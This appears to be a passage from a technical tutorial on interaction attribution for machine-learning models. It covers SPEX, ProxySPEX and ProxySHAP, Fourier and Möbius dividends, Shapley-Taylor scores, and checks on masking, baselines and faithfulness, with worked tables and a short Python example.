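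Because the AND-OR split is ambiguous, *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* proposes fitting several networks together. For each subset, the main penalty applies only to the largest interaction across the networks, so if one network has a strong interaction, the others can have the same one with little added penalty. The resulting lists overlap more and are slightly less sparse. This is a sensible way to choose between equally accurate descriptions, but the overlap comes partly from the method, so it isn't independent evidence that the networks process inputs in similar ways.

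### Interactions shared by language models

Lou and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting each language model separately. They compared pairs of open models, from the older BERT-large to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on 20 prompts of financial text and 20 from Wikipedia. For each pair and prompt, they picked a next word that both models ranked highly, then ran each model on all 1,024 masked versions of the prompt. They counted an interaction as shared if it was large in both models and had the same sign.

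Most interactions were not shared, with averages of 2 to 22 shared interactions per prediction and 58 to 78 unshared ones. The shared interactions were stronger, involved fewer words and mostly raised the score of the predicted word, while the others largely canceled one another out. By the researchers' measure, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the prediction among the more advanced models, even when the models came from different companies. The figures were lower for older models such as BERT-large and Falcon-7B.

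This percentage compares net effects, so it rises when the unshared interactions cancel. Suppose the shared interactions add up to +2, and the unshared ones are +10 and −9. The measure gives 2/(2 + 1), or 67%, although the shared interactions make up less than a tenth of the total strength. Choosing a word that both models favor probably also raises the percentage. The researchers call their study preliminary, and it doesn't cover closed frontier models or answers longer than one word.

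Their results also complicate the original claim. The unshared interactions are large enough to be on a model's list, yet Lou and colleagues think they behave more like noise than like meaningful patterns. If so, most of the 50 to 150 interactions for a prompt are not units of reasoning. The AND-OR split may instead have described the same behavior differently in the two models, as it did in two fits of a single BERT model. Fitting each model twice would show how many of the mismatches come from the method, but the study doesn't report doing this.

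## Finding the large interactions among hundreds of inputs

The exact counts of large dividends covered only about ten features per input. Three recent methods assume longer inputs also have only a few large terms, and search for those terms directly. SPEX and ProxySPEX look for large Fourier coefficients. ProxySHAP fits decision trees to the model's masked outputs and computes interaction scores from the trees.

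### Mixing coefficients and separating them again

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) measures sums of Fourier coefficients instead of single ones. If only a few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them, and further measurements show which one it is.

The masks come from a random wiring. The program connects each feature to a random selection of b switches and keeps the feature when an odd number of its switches are on. It then runs the model on all 2^b settings. For "absolutely not good", take two switches, with "not" on the first, "good" on the second and "absolutely" on both:

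| Switches on | Words kept | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 |
| first | absolutely, not | −1 |
| second | absolutely, good | 6 |
| both | not, good | −3 |

The Fourier transform of these four outputs gives four sums, and each of the phrase's eight coefficients falls into exactly one of them:

| Calculation | Sum | Coefficients in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| (0 − 1 + 6 − 3)/4 | 0.5 | ∅ (0.125) and ANG (0.375) |
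| (0 + 1 + 6 + 3)/4 | 2.5 | N (2.375) and AG (0.125) |
| (0 − 1 − 6 + 3)/4 | −1 | G (−0.625) and AN (−0.375) |
| (0 + 1 − 6 − 3)/4 | −2 | A (−0.125) and NG (−1.875) |

At this stage the program has computed the sums but not identified which coefficients each one contains. To identify them, it repeats the four runs with one word flipped, keeping the word where it was masked before and masking it where it was kept. A flip reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains that word and leaves the others unchanged.

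| Original sum | "Absolutely" flipped | "Not" flipped | "Good" flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.25 | −2.25 | 2.25 |
| −2 | −1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The sum of 2.5 changes sign only for "not", so its main term is N. The sum of −2 changes sign for "not" and for "good", so its main term is NG. With three words this takes more runs than there are coalitions, but the number of runs grows slowly with the number of features.

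Flipping one feature at a time would take 100 repeats for 100 features. SPEX can use 40 because it flips groups of features, which it takes from a BCH code, a kind of error-correcting code used in digital communications. The decoder treats the sign changes as a message in which some bits may be wrong. It is guaranteed to recover a set if the number of features in the set plus the number of misread signs is at most five, the limit that Kang and colleagues chose. This guarantee covers a set of three features with up to two misread signs, or a set of five with none. A refinement that tries several likely readings of the signs sometimes recovers sets beyond this limit.

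SPEX uses three random wirings because two coefficients that share a sum in one wiring usually fall in different sums in another. When the program identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums in all three wirings. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so the program repeats the decoding until it finds nothing new.

This works only if there are few large coefficients. Kang and colleagues used b = 8 for their main results, which gives 256 sums per wiring. If 100 large coefficients are spread among the sums at random, about 97% of them start out as the only large coefficient in their sum in at least one wiring. With 1,000 large coefficients, only about 6% do, so the subtraction has few coefficients to start from.

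### What SPEX costs

The number of model calls is the number of wirings times the number of switch settings times the number of runs with and without flips. For 100 features and b = 8, this is 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488. With b = 7, it would be half that. *ProxySPEX* gives a figure of about 20,000 calls for finding groups of up to five among 100 features. For 1,000 features and b = 8, SPEX needs 43,008 calls, only 37% more than for 100.

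An earlier algorithm, the Sparse Möbius Transform, searched for large dividends in a similar way. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) finds that most interactions in fine-tuned language models are close to zero, and gives the algorithm's running time as proportional to n × K × log n for K large dividends. But Kang and colleagues, several of whom worked on the algorithm, report that it fails in practice because computing the dividends amplifies errors in the outputs. SPEX reduces independent errors because each of its sums is an average of 256 outputs.

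### How much of the output the terms reproduce

The recovered terms form a surrogate, a formula v̂ that predicts the model's output for any coalition. Its faithfulness is

R² = 1 − Σ over S of [v̂(S) − v(S)]² / Σ over S of [v(S) − v̄]²

where v̄ is the average output over all coalitions. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction. An R² of 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse. For "absolutely not good" at k = 2, Shapley-Taylor scores have an R² of 0.96 and Faith-Banzhaf scores 0.99.

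With long inputs, researchers can only estimate R² from a sample. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 random masks for each input. These are their results for a DistilBERT sentiment model, with each row averaged over 20 reviews. LIME is a popular method that fits a formula with one term per word.

| Words in the review | SPEX | LIME | Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
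| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.30 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | not feasible |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |

Shapley-Taylor does badly here partly because its single-word scores measure each word's effect in an otherwise empty review, while a random mask keeps about half the words. Sampling error probably matters too, since at k = 3 the R² for reviews of 16 to 31 words was −711.

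SPEX found an average of 370 terms in the shortest reviews and 82 in the longest. R² fell over the same range, and the number of sums stayed at 256 per wiring, so SPEX may have missed more terms in the longer reviews. The lower count therefore doesn't show that the model treats long reviews more simply.

Results were weaker for question answering. On DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, SPEX's R² was 0.48 to 0.67, compared with 0.29 to 0.46 for LIME. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, it was 0.57 to 0.87. The top HotpotQA interactions overlapped with the sentences that human annotators marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations are a flat list, while SPEX outputs combinations. The overlap shows that SPEX picked relevant sentences, but not that it grouped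 them correctly.

A more direct test used a trolley problem, rewritten so that the trolley is heading away from the five people. The correct response to "You should not pull the lever" is then "True", but GPT-4o mini answered "False" 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with synonyms made little difference, while replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This is good evidence that "trolley" alone was not the cause. The paper doesn't report the effect of replacing only "pulling" and "lever", which would have shown whether all four words were needed.

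### Large interactions that come with their subsets

ProxySPEX adds an assumption in order to save calls. It expects a large Fourier coefficient for a group to come with large coefficients for some of its subsets. The researchers measure this with the direct subset rate. Let F be the list of the q largest coefficients. Then

rate = (1/q) × Σ over S in F of (share of the sets S ∖ {i}, for i in S, that are also in F)

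The empty set counts as 1. If the list contains ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three sets count as 1 each. The pair {1, 3} counts as ½ because {1} is on the list and {3} isn't. The rate is 3½/4, or 87.5%.

On 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the rate stayed above 80% for every list length tried. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single feature counts fully whenever the empty set is on the list. For example, a list with the empty set, 90 single features and ten pairs made of other features has a rate of 90%, even though no feature in those pairs is listed by itself. The staircase rate, which was nearly 100%, is better evidence because it counts a set only if the set can be built up one feature at a time with every set along the way also on the list. Both rates describe only the terms that SPEX found.

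Boosted trees are good at learning functions of this kind. They are decision trees fitted one after another, each to the errors that the earlier trees left. A tree usually splits first on a feature that matters by itself, and then looks for another feature that matters within each branch. ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Run the model on random masks that keep each feature with probability ½.
2. Fit boosted trees that predict the output from the mask.
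3. Convert the trees to Fourier coefficients. Starting from the leaves, each split gives every set the average of its coefficients in the two branches. It also creates a new set by adding the split feature, with half the difference between the branches, absent minus present.
4. Keep the largest coefficients and, if it helps on held-out masks, refit them by regression.

The researchers tested it on four datasets:

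| Dataset | Features per input | Model | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256–512 words | DistilBERT | 20 |
| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences | Llama | 50 |
| DROP | 256–512 words | Llama | 50 |
| MS-COCO photos with captions | 60–85 image patches and words | CLIP | 50 |

(The main text of the paper names Llama models with 8 billion parameters for the two question-answering tasks, while its appendix names one with 3 billion.)

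On the reviews and the captioned photos, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's R² with about a tenth of the calls. The saving in total time was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. Across the four datasets, R² was roughly 15% to 25% higher than for a lasso with one term per feature. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep nearly all the accuracy on reviews and photos, although a 400-word review has 79,800 pairs of words, not counting larger groups.

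In the largest application, the features were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard photo dataset, and each model call required training a network on half of them. The researchers reused 300,000 trained networks from an earlier project. ProxySPEX found pairs of near-duplicate images that made each other redundant, and pairs from different classes that seemed to help jointly. The researchers judged these pairs by eye, and acknowledge that one supposedly helpful pair consisted of redundant bird images.

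### Attention heads as features

The same search can be applied to components inside a language model, such as attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. *ProxySPEX* treats the 96 heads in three neighboring layers as features and masks a head by setting its output to zero. The value function is the share of 120 US history questions that the model answers correctly with the remaining heads.

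They measured 5,000 random subsets for each of three groups of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), at about 1.7 seconds per subset. They then used the surrogate to choose which heads to keep and tested the reduced model on the other 111 questions. ProxySPEX's choices gave higher accuracy than both a lasso's choices and the best of 5,000 random subsets. With only 111 questions, though, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

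In the early layers, the heads contributed mostly independently. In the later layers, interactions made up more of the surrogate, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. The masking rule causes some of these same-layer interactions. After removing heads, the researchers scaled up the rest of the layer to compensate, so each head's contribution depends on how many other heads in the layer remain. But the rule is the same at every depth, so it doesn't obviously explain why interactions increase in later layers.

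Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, searched for important heads in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They ignored interactions and fitted a lasso with one term per head. Removing just five of the heads they found reduced performance on the target task by up to 60%, and the search took up to 50 times fewer evaluations than testing heads one at a time. Single-head scores therefore seem to be enough to locate the heads a skill depends on. But the model performed poorly when they kept only the important heads and removed most of the others, so these scores are not enough to describe how the heads work together.

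### From Fourier terms to Shapley-Taylor scores

The earlier formula for turning Fourier coefficients into dividends also works on a short list of terms: a coefficient c for a set T adds (−2)^|S| × c to the dividend of every subset S of T. A program can then divide the large dividends among groups of size k as usual. Neither step needs to list all 2^n coalitions:

```python
from itertools import combinations
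from math import comb

def dividends(fourier):
    m = {}
    for T, c in fourier.items():
        for s in range(len(T) + 1):
            for S in combinations(T, s):
                m[S] = m.get(S, 0) + (-2)**s * c
    return m

def shapley_taylor(m, k):
    scores = {}
    for T, d in m.items():
        if T:
            s = min(len(T), k)
            for S in combinations(T, s):
                scores[S] = scores.get(S, 0) + d / comb(len(T), s)
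    return scores

fourier = {"": 0.125, "A": -0.125, "N": 2.375, "G": -0.625,
           "AN": -0.375, "AG": 0.125, "NG": -1.875, "ANG": 0.375}
fourier = {tuple(T): c for T, c in fourier.items()}

print(shapley_taylor(dividends(fourier), 2))
# A: 0, N: -1, G: 4, AN: -1, AG: 1, NG: -7
```

(The last line shows the output in shortened form. The features in each set must always be in the same order.)

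Converting Fourier terms to dividends can make the list much longer. In an input with 1,000 features, 200 Fourier terms on five features each, with no feature shared between terms, become 6,201 dividends. The conversion adds no terms if the Fourier list already contains every subset of its sets, so hierarchy also helps to keep the explanation short.

Errors also get larger. Suppose the outputs have a standard deviation of 1 across random masks, and the surrogate misses one five-feature coefficient of 0.316. Its R² is still 0.9, but the dividend of those five features is off by 32 × 0.316, or about 10. Shapley-Taylor scores at k = 2 are much less affected, because dividends of opposite signs cancel when the index divides them among pairs. Each pair score is off by 0.8 × 0.316, or about 0.25, and each single score by about 0.63. So a surrogate with a high R² can give usable pair scores even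 when its dividends for large groups are too inaccurate to use.

### Reading the scores from the leaves

ProxySHAP, from Thies and colleagues, skips the Fourier step and computes scores from the trees' leaves, using the exact method for forests described earlier. Consider a leaf with output c that requires r features to be present and ℓ to be absent. It contributes to the Shapley-Taylor score of a group S of size k only if it tests every member of S. If u of those members must be absent, the contribution is c times

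(−1)^u × k × (r + u − k)! × (ℓ − u + k − 1)! / (r + ℓ)!

A tree with six leaves reproduces the whole table for "absolutely not good". It splits on "good" first, then on "not", and tests "absolutely" only if "good" is present. At k = 2, four leaves contribute to the score of "absolutely" and "good":

| Present | Absent | Output | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | absolutely, not | 4 | −⅔ | −2⅔ |
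| absolutely, good | not | 6 | ⅔ | 4 |
| not, good | absolutely | −3 | −⅓ | 1 |
| all three | none | −4 | ⅓ | −1⅓ |

The contributions add up to 1, as before. Fourier extraction can produce up to 4^d coefficients from a tree of depth d, and Thies and colleagues found that reading the leaves was usually at least two times faster, and sometimes more than 10,000 times faster. Reading the leaves also avoids discarding terms. The version of ProxySPEX they tested keeps only the coefficients that make up 95% of the sum of squared coefficients, so it can drop many small ones that together affect the scores.

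The scores are exact for the trees, but the trees only approximate the model. Because the indices are linear,

score for v = score for v̂ + score for (v − v̂)

ProxySHAP can estimate the last term by applying SHAP-IQ's sampling method to the trees' errors on the masks it has already run. With enough samples, this correction removes the bias, but it adds noise, and the variance bound for Shapley interactions grows as n^(k − 1). Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of samples is far above n^(k − 1). In their tests, it improved pair scores with up to 90 features when samples were plentiful, but it made triple scores worse beyond about 30 features, even with large samples.

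The comparison covered 54 datasets with 12 to 1,776 features: 46 tables, six image or text datasets and two molecule datasets. ProxySHAP generally had the lowest error with both few and many model calls. Previously, ProxySPEX was the strongest method with few calls and KernelSHAP-IQ with many. KernelSHAP-IQ still had lower error for pairs on some tables with 33 to 36 features when it had enough calls. The accuracy tests covered Shapley and Banzhaf interactions, so they don't show how well ProxySHAP estimates Shapley-Taylor scores.

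The evidence is weaker for inputs with hundreds of features. For every table with more than 25 features, the model being explained was a set of boosted trees, which gives a tree-based method an advantage. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this. ProxySHAP also did well on other kinds of model, but none of those had more than 100 features. Thies and colleagues also ran ProxySPEX with default tree settings instead of its usual tuning, so that both methods would use the same trees. This isolates the effect of the extraction step but probably understates how well ProxySPEX can perform.

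With more than 1,000 features, 2,000 trees of depth three did much better than the default of 100 trees of depth six. However, trees of depth three can't contain a dividend for more than three features, so this setting rules out larger interactions.

### When the search misses an interaction

Tree-based methods can fail when a group of features has a large interaction but none of its subsets does. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is present. With random masks, the average output is ½ whether or not the first feature is present, and the same is true of the second. Splitting on either feature alone gains nothing, so a tree has no basis for choosing its first split. *ProxySPEX* confirms this weakness on an artificial function with ten Fourier terms, each involving five features, and no terms for their subsets. SPEX is better suited to such a function because it only requires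 the sets to be few and small. Another option is to replace the trees with a different surrogate, such as TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that TabPFN captures interactions in functions with few Fourier terms, though the groups in its tests were small.

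SPEX is more sensitive to having too few masks. With b = 4, it needs only 1,968 calls for 100 features, but each wiring then has only 16 sums, so 100 large coefficients would average about six per sum. In the *ProxySPEX* comparison, SPEX became competitive with a simple lasso only at the larger budgets. When both methods had to pick the features whose removal would change the output most, SPEX beat the lasso only on film reviews.

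Both of these failures lower R² on new masks, so an analyst can notice them. A surrogate that fits typical masks but not the full input is harder to catch. Among random masks of 100 features, 96% keep between 40 and 60. The earlier joint effect of 1 that needs ten features occurs in one mask out of 1,024. Its Fourier transform spreads it over 1,024 coefficients of about 0.001 each, so SPEX and ProxySPEX would probably both miss it. If the rest of the output has a standard deviation of 1 and the surrogate reproduces it perfectly, R² is still 0.999, but the prediction for the full input, which is the one the user asked about, is off by 1.

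ProxySHAP reduces this risk by sampling every coalition size with equal probability, so all ten features are present in one mask out of 11 on average. Its default trees of depth six still can't represent a ten-feature dividend exactly, but they can learn from masks in which the effect occurs.

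## Checking that the scores explain the model

An analyst should run several tests before trusting a set of interaction scores, because no single test, including R², catches every error. The analyst should check the masking rule first, because every later check depends on it.

### Change the baseline

A model that multiplies its two inputs, f = x₁x₂, outputs 6 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, and we want to explain that output.

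| Inputs kept | Output, baseline (0, 0) | Output, baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ | 0 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 3 |
| both | 6 | 6 |

With the baseline (0, 0), each single feature has a dividend of 0 and the pair has a dividend of 6. With the baseline (1, 1), the single features have dividends of 2 − 1 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, and the pair has a dividend of 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula. For a baseline (b₁, b₂), the pair's dividend is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂), and the single features' dividends are b₂(x₁ − b₁) and b₁(x₂ − b₂). The baseline (3, 1) gives the pair −2, so even the sign depends on the baseline. A feature that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero in every group that contains it, which is a problem for black patches in an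 image when the baseline is black.

Sarpong and Commey object to this dependence only when researchers don't state the baseline or present their scores as the only possible ones.

The common masking rules have different weaknesses:

| Replacement for a removed feature | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Zero | Zero may be a meaningful value, such as a black pixel |
| The average value | The average may describe nothing real, such as a customer who is 20% a smoker |
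| A mask token, or deleting the word | The model may not have learned to handle the gap |
| Values from random rows of the data | The combinations may be impossible, and each output takes many model calls |
| Values from rows that resemble the kept features | Features can get credit for what they reveal about other features |

The last two rules also change the interactions. When random rows supply the missing values, the product model's pair dividend becomes (x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂) + σ₁₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the features' averages and σ₁₂ is their covariance. If both averages are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, the pair scores 2.5 instead of 2.

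Matching rows can create an interaction in a model that has none. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂, and the inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the output is 5. Keeping only x₁ = 2 makes the expected x₂ equal to 1.6, so the average output is 3.6. Keeping only x₂ = 3 gives 5.4. The pair's dividend is then 5 − 3.6 − 5.4 + 0 = −4. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, Fumagalli and colleagues found that matching rows gave a feature the model didn't use as large an effect as the three it did use.

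The practical test is to repeat the analysis with a second reasonable rule. Oh did this for single-feature importance, comparing the rankings obtained with random rows to those obtained with matching rows. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.80 to 0.82 on insurance data but only 0.47 to 0.58 on Californian house prices, where features such as latitude and longitude are strongly correlated. If a conclusion holds under only one rule, the analyst should report it as a finding about that rule.

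### Look at the masked inputs

The next step is to run the model on the empty input. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a sentiment model whose scores run from −1 to 1. The model gave "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" a score of 0.81, and it gave the fully masked sentence a score of 0.54, which is v(∅). The interaction scores divide up only the difference of about 0.28. The model's lean toward praise is in v(∅), so a reader who sees only the interaction scores will miss it.

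Partly masked inputs can be misleading too. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that an image classifier correctly labels "tumor". When irrelevant patches were blacked out, the prediction changed to "healthy", even though the tumor was still visible.

Researchers can measure the bias that masking introduces by masking many inputs at random and comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after. If p is a class's share of the predictions on complete inputs and q its share on masked ones, the bias is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over the classes. Identical shares give 0. If masking changes the predictions from an even split to 90% "healthy" and 10% "tumor", the bias is 0.37. Some bias is expected when almost all of the input is masked, because a sensible classifier will then pick the most common class.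 A large bias is more worrying when most of the input is still visible.

This distortion can look like an interaction. If a classifier outputs 1 for the complete scan and 0 when any patch is black, its only non-zero dividend belongs to the full set of patches. At k = 2, the Shapley-Taylor index divides that dividend equally among all pairs. A long list of nearly equal pair scores is therefore a reason to suspect the masking.

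Sridhar and colleagues compared several remedies on medical images, exam questions and tables. Replacing black patches with average pixels, or deleting words instead of substituting a placeholder, gave inconsistent results. Using the tree library XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse on two of the three tables. Retraining on masked inputs reduced the bias sharply on images and tables, but it takes a lot of computation and is impossible for a model behind a paid interface.

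Their own method leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its raw class scores with a linear formula, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on complete ones. This often did as well as retraining or better. A single linear formula can't create interactions if the raw class scores have none, but the researchers recommend a separate formula for each masking rate, and separate formulas can. Adding a different constant c(s) to the outputs for each coalition size s changes every pair's dividend by c(2) − 2c(1) + c(0). The interaction scores also now describe the adjusted model.

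Sarpong and Commey describe an attack that exploits unrealistic masked inputs. The model discriminates on real data but not on the artificial inputs that explanation methods generate, so good results on masked inputs don't rule out the attack.

### Check the sums, then plant an answer

Shapley-Taylor, n-Shapley and Faith-Shap scores must add up to v(*N*) − v(∅). If they don't, there is a mistake in the program or in the output it explains, such as mixing probabilities with log-odds. The analyst learns very little from a correct total, and Sarpong and Commey call the check trivial for methods that satisfy it by construction.

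A planted test is more informative. The analyst replaces the model with a function whose interactions are known and runs the same program on it:

```python
def planted(S):                       # ten features, numbered 0 to 9
    def has(*T):
        return all(S >> i & 1 for i in T)
    return 2*has(0) + 3*has(1, 2) - 4*has(3, 4, 5)

print(pair_scores(planted, 10, 1000))
```

At k = 2, the pair {1, 2} should score exactly 3. The three pairs within {3, 4, 5} should each score about −1.33, with a standard error of 0.06 after 1,000 orders. The other 41 pairs should score exactly 0, and a non-zero score among them usually means that the program has mixed up its coalitions. The planted groups should be as large and as weak as those the analyst hopes to find in the real model, because recovering smaller or stronger groups is easier and gives little evidence that the program can find the harder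 ones.

Some researchers plant interactions in data and train a model on it. If the scores then miss a planted interaction, the scoring method may have failed or the model may have learned something else. Oh separated these two sources of error. When the true function served as the model, pair scores from n-Shapley values ranked the planted pairs first every time. With fitted models, about 94% to 95% of the top-ranked pairs were planted. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the problem by supplying handcrafted models along with the synthetic data, so the correct scores follow from the model.

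Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, included the Shapley-Taylor index in a test of this kind. They generated data with ten independent features, added interactions between 20 of the 45 possible pairs, and trained a network whose predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the true values. They then removed interactions from the data in the order each method ranked them, retrained the network and measured how quickly its error grew. Shapley-Taylor and the Shapley interaction index did as well as their own method, which uses second derivatives, on all five types of interaction. The test measures only the ranking, so a method could do well even if the size of every score were wrong.

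Comparing estimates with exact scores on a few small real inputs is a useful next step after the planted test, and is worth repeating whenever the baseline changes. *TN-SHAP-G* reports this comparison for 30 small molecules per baseline. The estimated pair scores had a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with the exact ones when the baseline was zeros or averages, but 0.72 when it was ones, which spread the outputs about thirty times as widely. The single-feature scores stayed at 0.976 or above, so checking only those would have missed the weaker pair estimates.

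### Predict outputs that the scores have not seen

A correct sum doesn't show that the scores predict the values of other coalitions, because efficiency is only one equation. With 20 features and k = 2, there are 210 scores, and 209 of them could take any value as long as the last one makes up the difference.

The three-word example shows how little the total guarantees. Each of these sets of scores adds up to −4, the output for "absolutely not good":

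| Scores | R² over all eight coalitions |
|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 0.96 |
| Shapley values (0, −5 and 1) | 0.15 |
| −4 for "absolutely" and 0 for everything else | −0.91 |

The analyst should set aside some masks before fitting and compute R² on those. *ProxySPEX* uses 1,000 test masks per input. The analyst should also test masks that keep nearly all or nearly none of the features, which random masks rarely do, and report the error on the full input separately. If R² is high on the masks used for fitting but low on new ones, the scores were fitted to noise. If it is low on both, k may be too small or the search may have missed important groups.

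A second test removes the features that the scores rank as most influential and measures how far the output moves. The predicted drop in the output is the sum of every score that involves a removed feature. At k = 2, for example, "not" and "good" have a Shapley-Taylor pair score of −7, but removing both words raises the output by only 4, from −4 to 0. This matches the scores, because the removal also deletes the single-word scores of −1 and 4 and the scores of −1 and 1 for the words' pairs with "absolutely". An analyst who counted only the pair score would expect a rise of 7 and wrongly reject the explanation.

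Removal tests do not distinguish well between methods. In Oh's wine data, removing the top features lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.155 for SHAP, 0.148 for LIME and 0.146 for Oh's method, compared with 0.097 for a random ranking. Methods that score only single features passed easily, so passing is weak evidence that the interactions are right.

Removal also produces unrealistic inputs, and this alone may change the output. Retraining the model after each removal, as Janizek and colleagues did, avoids this problem. But when features are correlated, the retrained model can replace the removed feature with one the original model didn't use, which makes an important feature look unnecessary.

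### Repeat the analysis

An analyst who samples coalitions should repeat the run with new random samples and report how much each score varies. Replacement rows are a separate source of noise. Oh explained the same ten predictions ten times, with new replacement rows each time. The n-Shapley scores of the planted pairs had a standard deviation of about 31% of their average, and the rankings of pairs from different runs had a Kendall's τ of 0.77. The calculation already used every coalition, so this variation could not have been reduced by adding more.

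Another check is to compare Shapley-Taylor scores at k = 2 and k = 3. Scores for single features must be identical, so any difference comes from a programming error or sampling noise in the outputs. Pair scores may change, and a large change means that groups of three or more features matter.

Regrouping features gives another exact test. The dividend of a merged feature should equal the sum of the dividends of its parts and their combinations, as the −3 for "not" and "good" did. If the two differ for a real model, masking the merged feature produced a different input from masking its parts, which can happen when a tokenizer splits the text differently.

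These repetitions don't show whether another model trained on the same data would have the same interactions. *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tests this by comparing pair rankings across separately trained networks. If agreement is low, nobody should treat one network's interactions as a property of the data, though the scores can still be correct for each network.

### Read negative pairs with care

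A negative pair score has at least two common meanings. Suppose one model outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is present, and another outputs 1 if x₁ is present and x₂ is not. Both features are present in the input.

| Dividend | x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ AND NOT x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| pair | −1 | −1 |

In the first model the features are substitutes, and in the second x₂ cancels the effect of x₁. Only the individual score of x₂ differs between the two models.

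The labels that Oh gave to the wine predictions come from a taxonomy that makes this distinction. For each feature i it uses three quantities, written here for a fixed baseline:

- alone: a = v({i}) − v(∅)
- in context: b = v(*N*) − v(*N* ∖ {i})
- everything else: c = v(*N* ∖ {i}) − v(∅)

The analyst picks a threshold τ, the smallest effect worth counting, and applies these rules in order:

1. Inactive: a and b are both within τ of zero.
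2. Standalone: a and b differ by at most τ, or by at most a tenth of the larger one.
3. Reversed: a and b both exceed τ in size and have opposite signs.
4. Amplified: b is larger in size than a.
5. Redundant: c has the same sign as a and is at least half the size of b − a.
6. Gated: anything left over.

| Feature | a | b | c | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ in x₁ OR x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | redundant |
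| x₁ in x₁ AND NOT x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | gated |
| x₂ in x₁ AND NOT x₂ | 0 | −1 | 1 | amplified |
| "good" in "absolutely not good" | 4 | −3 | −1 | reversed |
| "absolutely" in "absolutely not good" | 0 | −1 | −3 | amplified |

The labels need only 2n + 2 outputs, and they assign an effect to "absolutely" even though its Shapley value is zero. The switch x₂ has an effect only when x₁ is present for it to switch off, so the label "amplified" is accurate, though it is an odd word for a switch.

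In Oh's tests on fitted models, the sign and size of a feature's own score and its pair score never distinguished redundant features from gated ones. The taxonomy correctly identified 74% of the redundant features and 76% of the gated ones. Adding the scores of all the other features to n-Shapley values worked about as well, so an analyst who already has a full set of interaction scores can derive the labels from them.

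Labels on fitted models matched those on the true function 60% to 70% of the time when τ was 1% of the output's standard deviation, and about 95% of the time when it was 10%. The labels also describe what the model relies on, which can differ from the relationships in the data. When one column was a near-copy of another, XGBoost mostly used the original, so the copy was labeled inactive rather than redundant in 72% of cases.

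### Effects, mechanisms and causes

All the scores so far describe effects on the output but don't show how the network produces it. Janizek and colleagues require interaction scores to be the same for any two models that compute the same function, whatever their internal structure, and every index based on v meets this requirement. For example, one network could compute x₁ OR x₂ by taking the larger input, and another could compute x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The pair's score is −1 in both cases, though only the second network multiplies the inputs. *ProxySPEX* treats finding the combinations that matter as a first step and leaves how the model computes with them to studies of its internals.

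The scores also don't describe causes in the world. Oh checked the estimated effect of smoking in the insurance model by switching each customer's smoking status and rerunning the model. The two measures of the effect had a correlation of 0.96. This confirms how the model responds when the entry changes, but it doesn't show how quitting would affect a customer's medical bills.

Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, set out what a causal version needs. The value function becomes

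v(S) = E[ Y | do(S = x_S) ]

which is the average outcome Y if someone intervened to set the features in S to their values in x. Computing it requires a structural causal model, meaning a graph of which variables affect which others, plus an equation for each variable.

The causal scores can differ from the model's scores even in a simple case. Suppose family income affects exam results only by paying for tutoring. Each unit of income buys one unit of tutoring, which adds one point to the result. In a model that predicts the result from tutoring alone, income and the pair both score 0. For a student one unit above average on both, the causal game gives income and tutoring a score of 1 each and the pair −1, because raising income adds nothing once tutoring is fixed.

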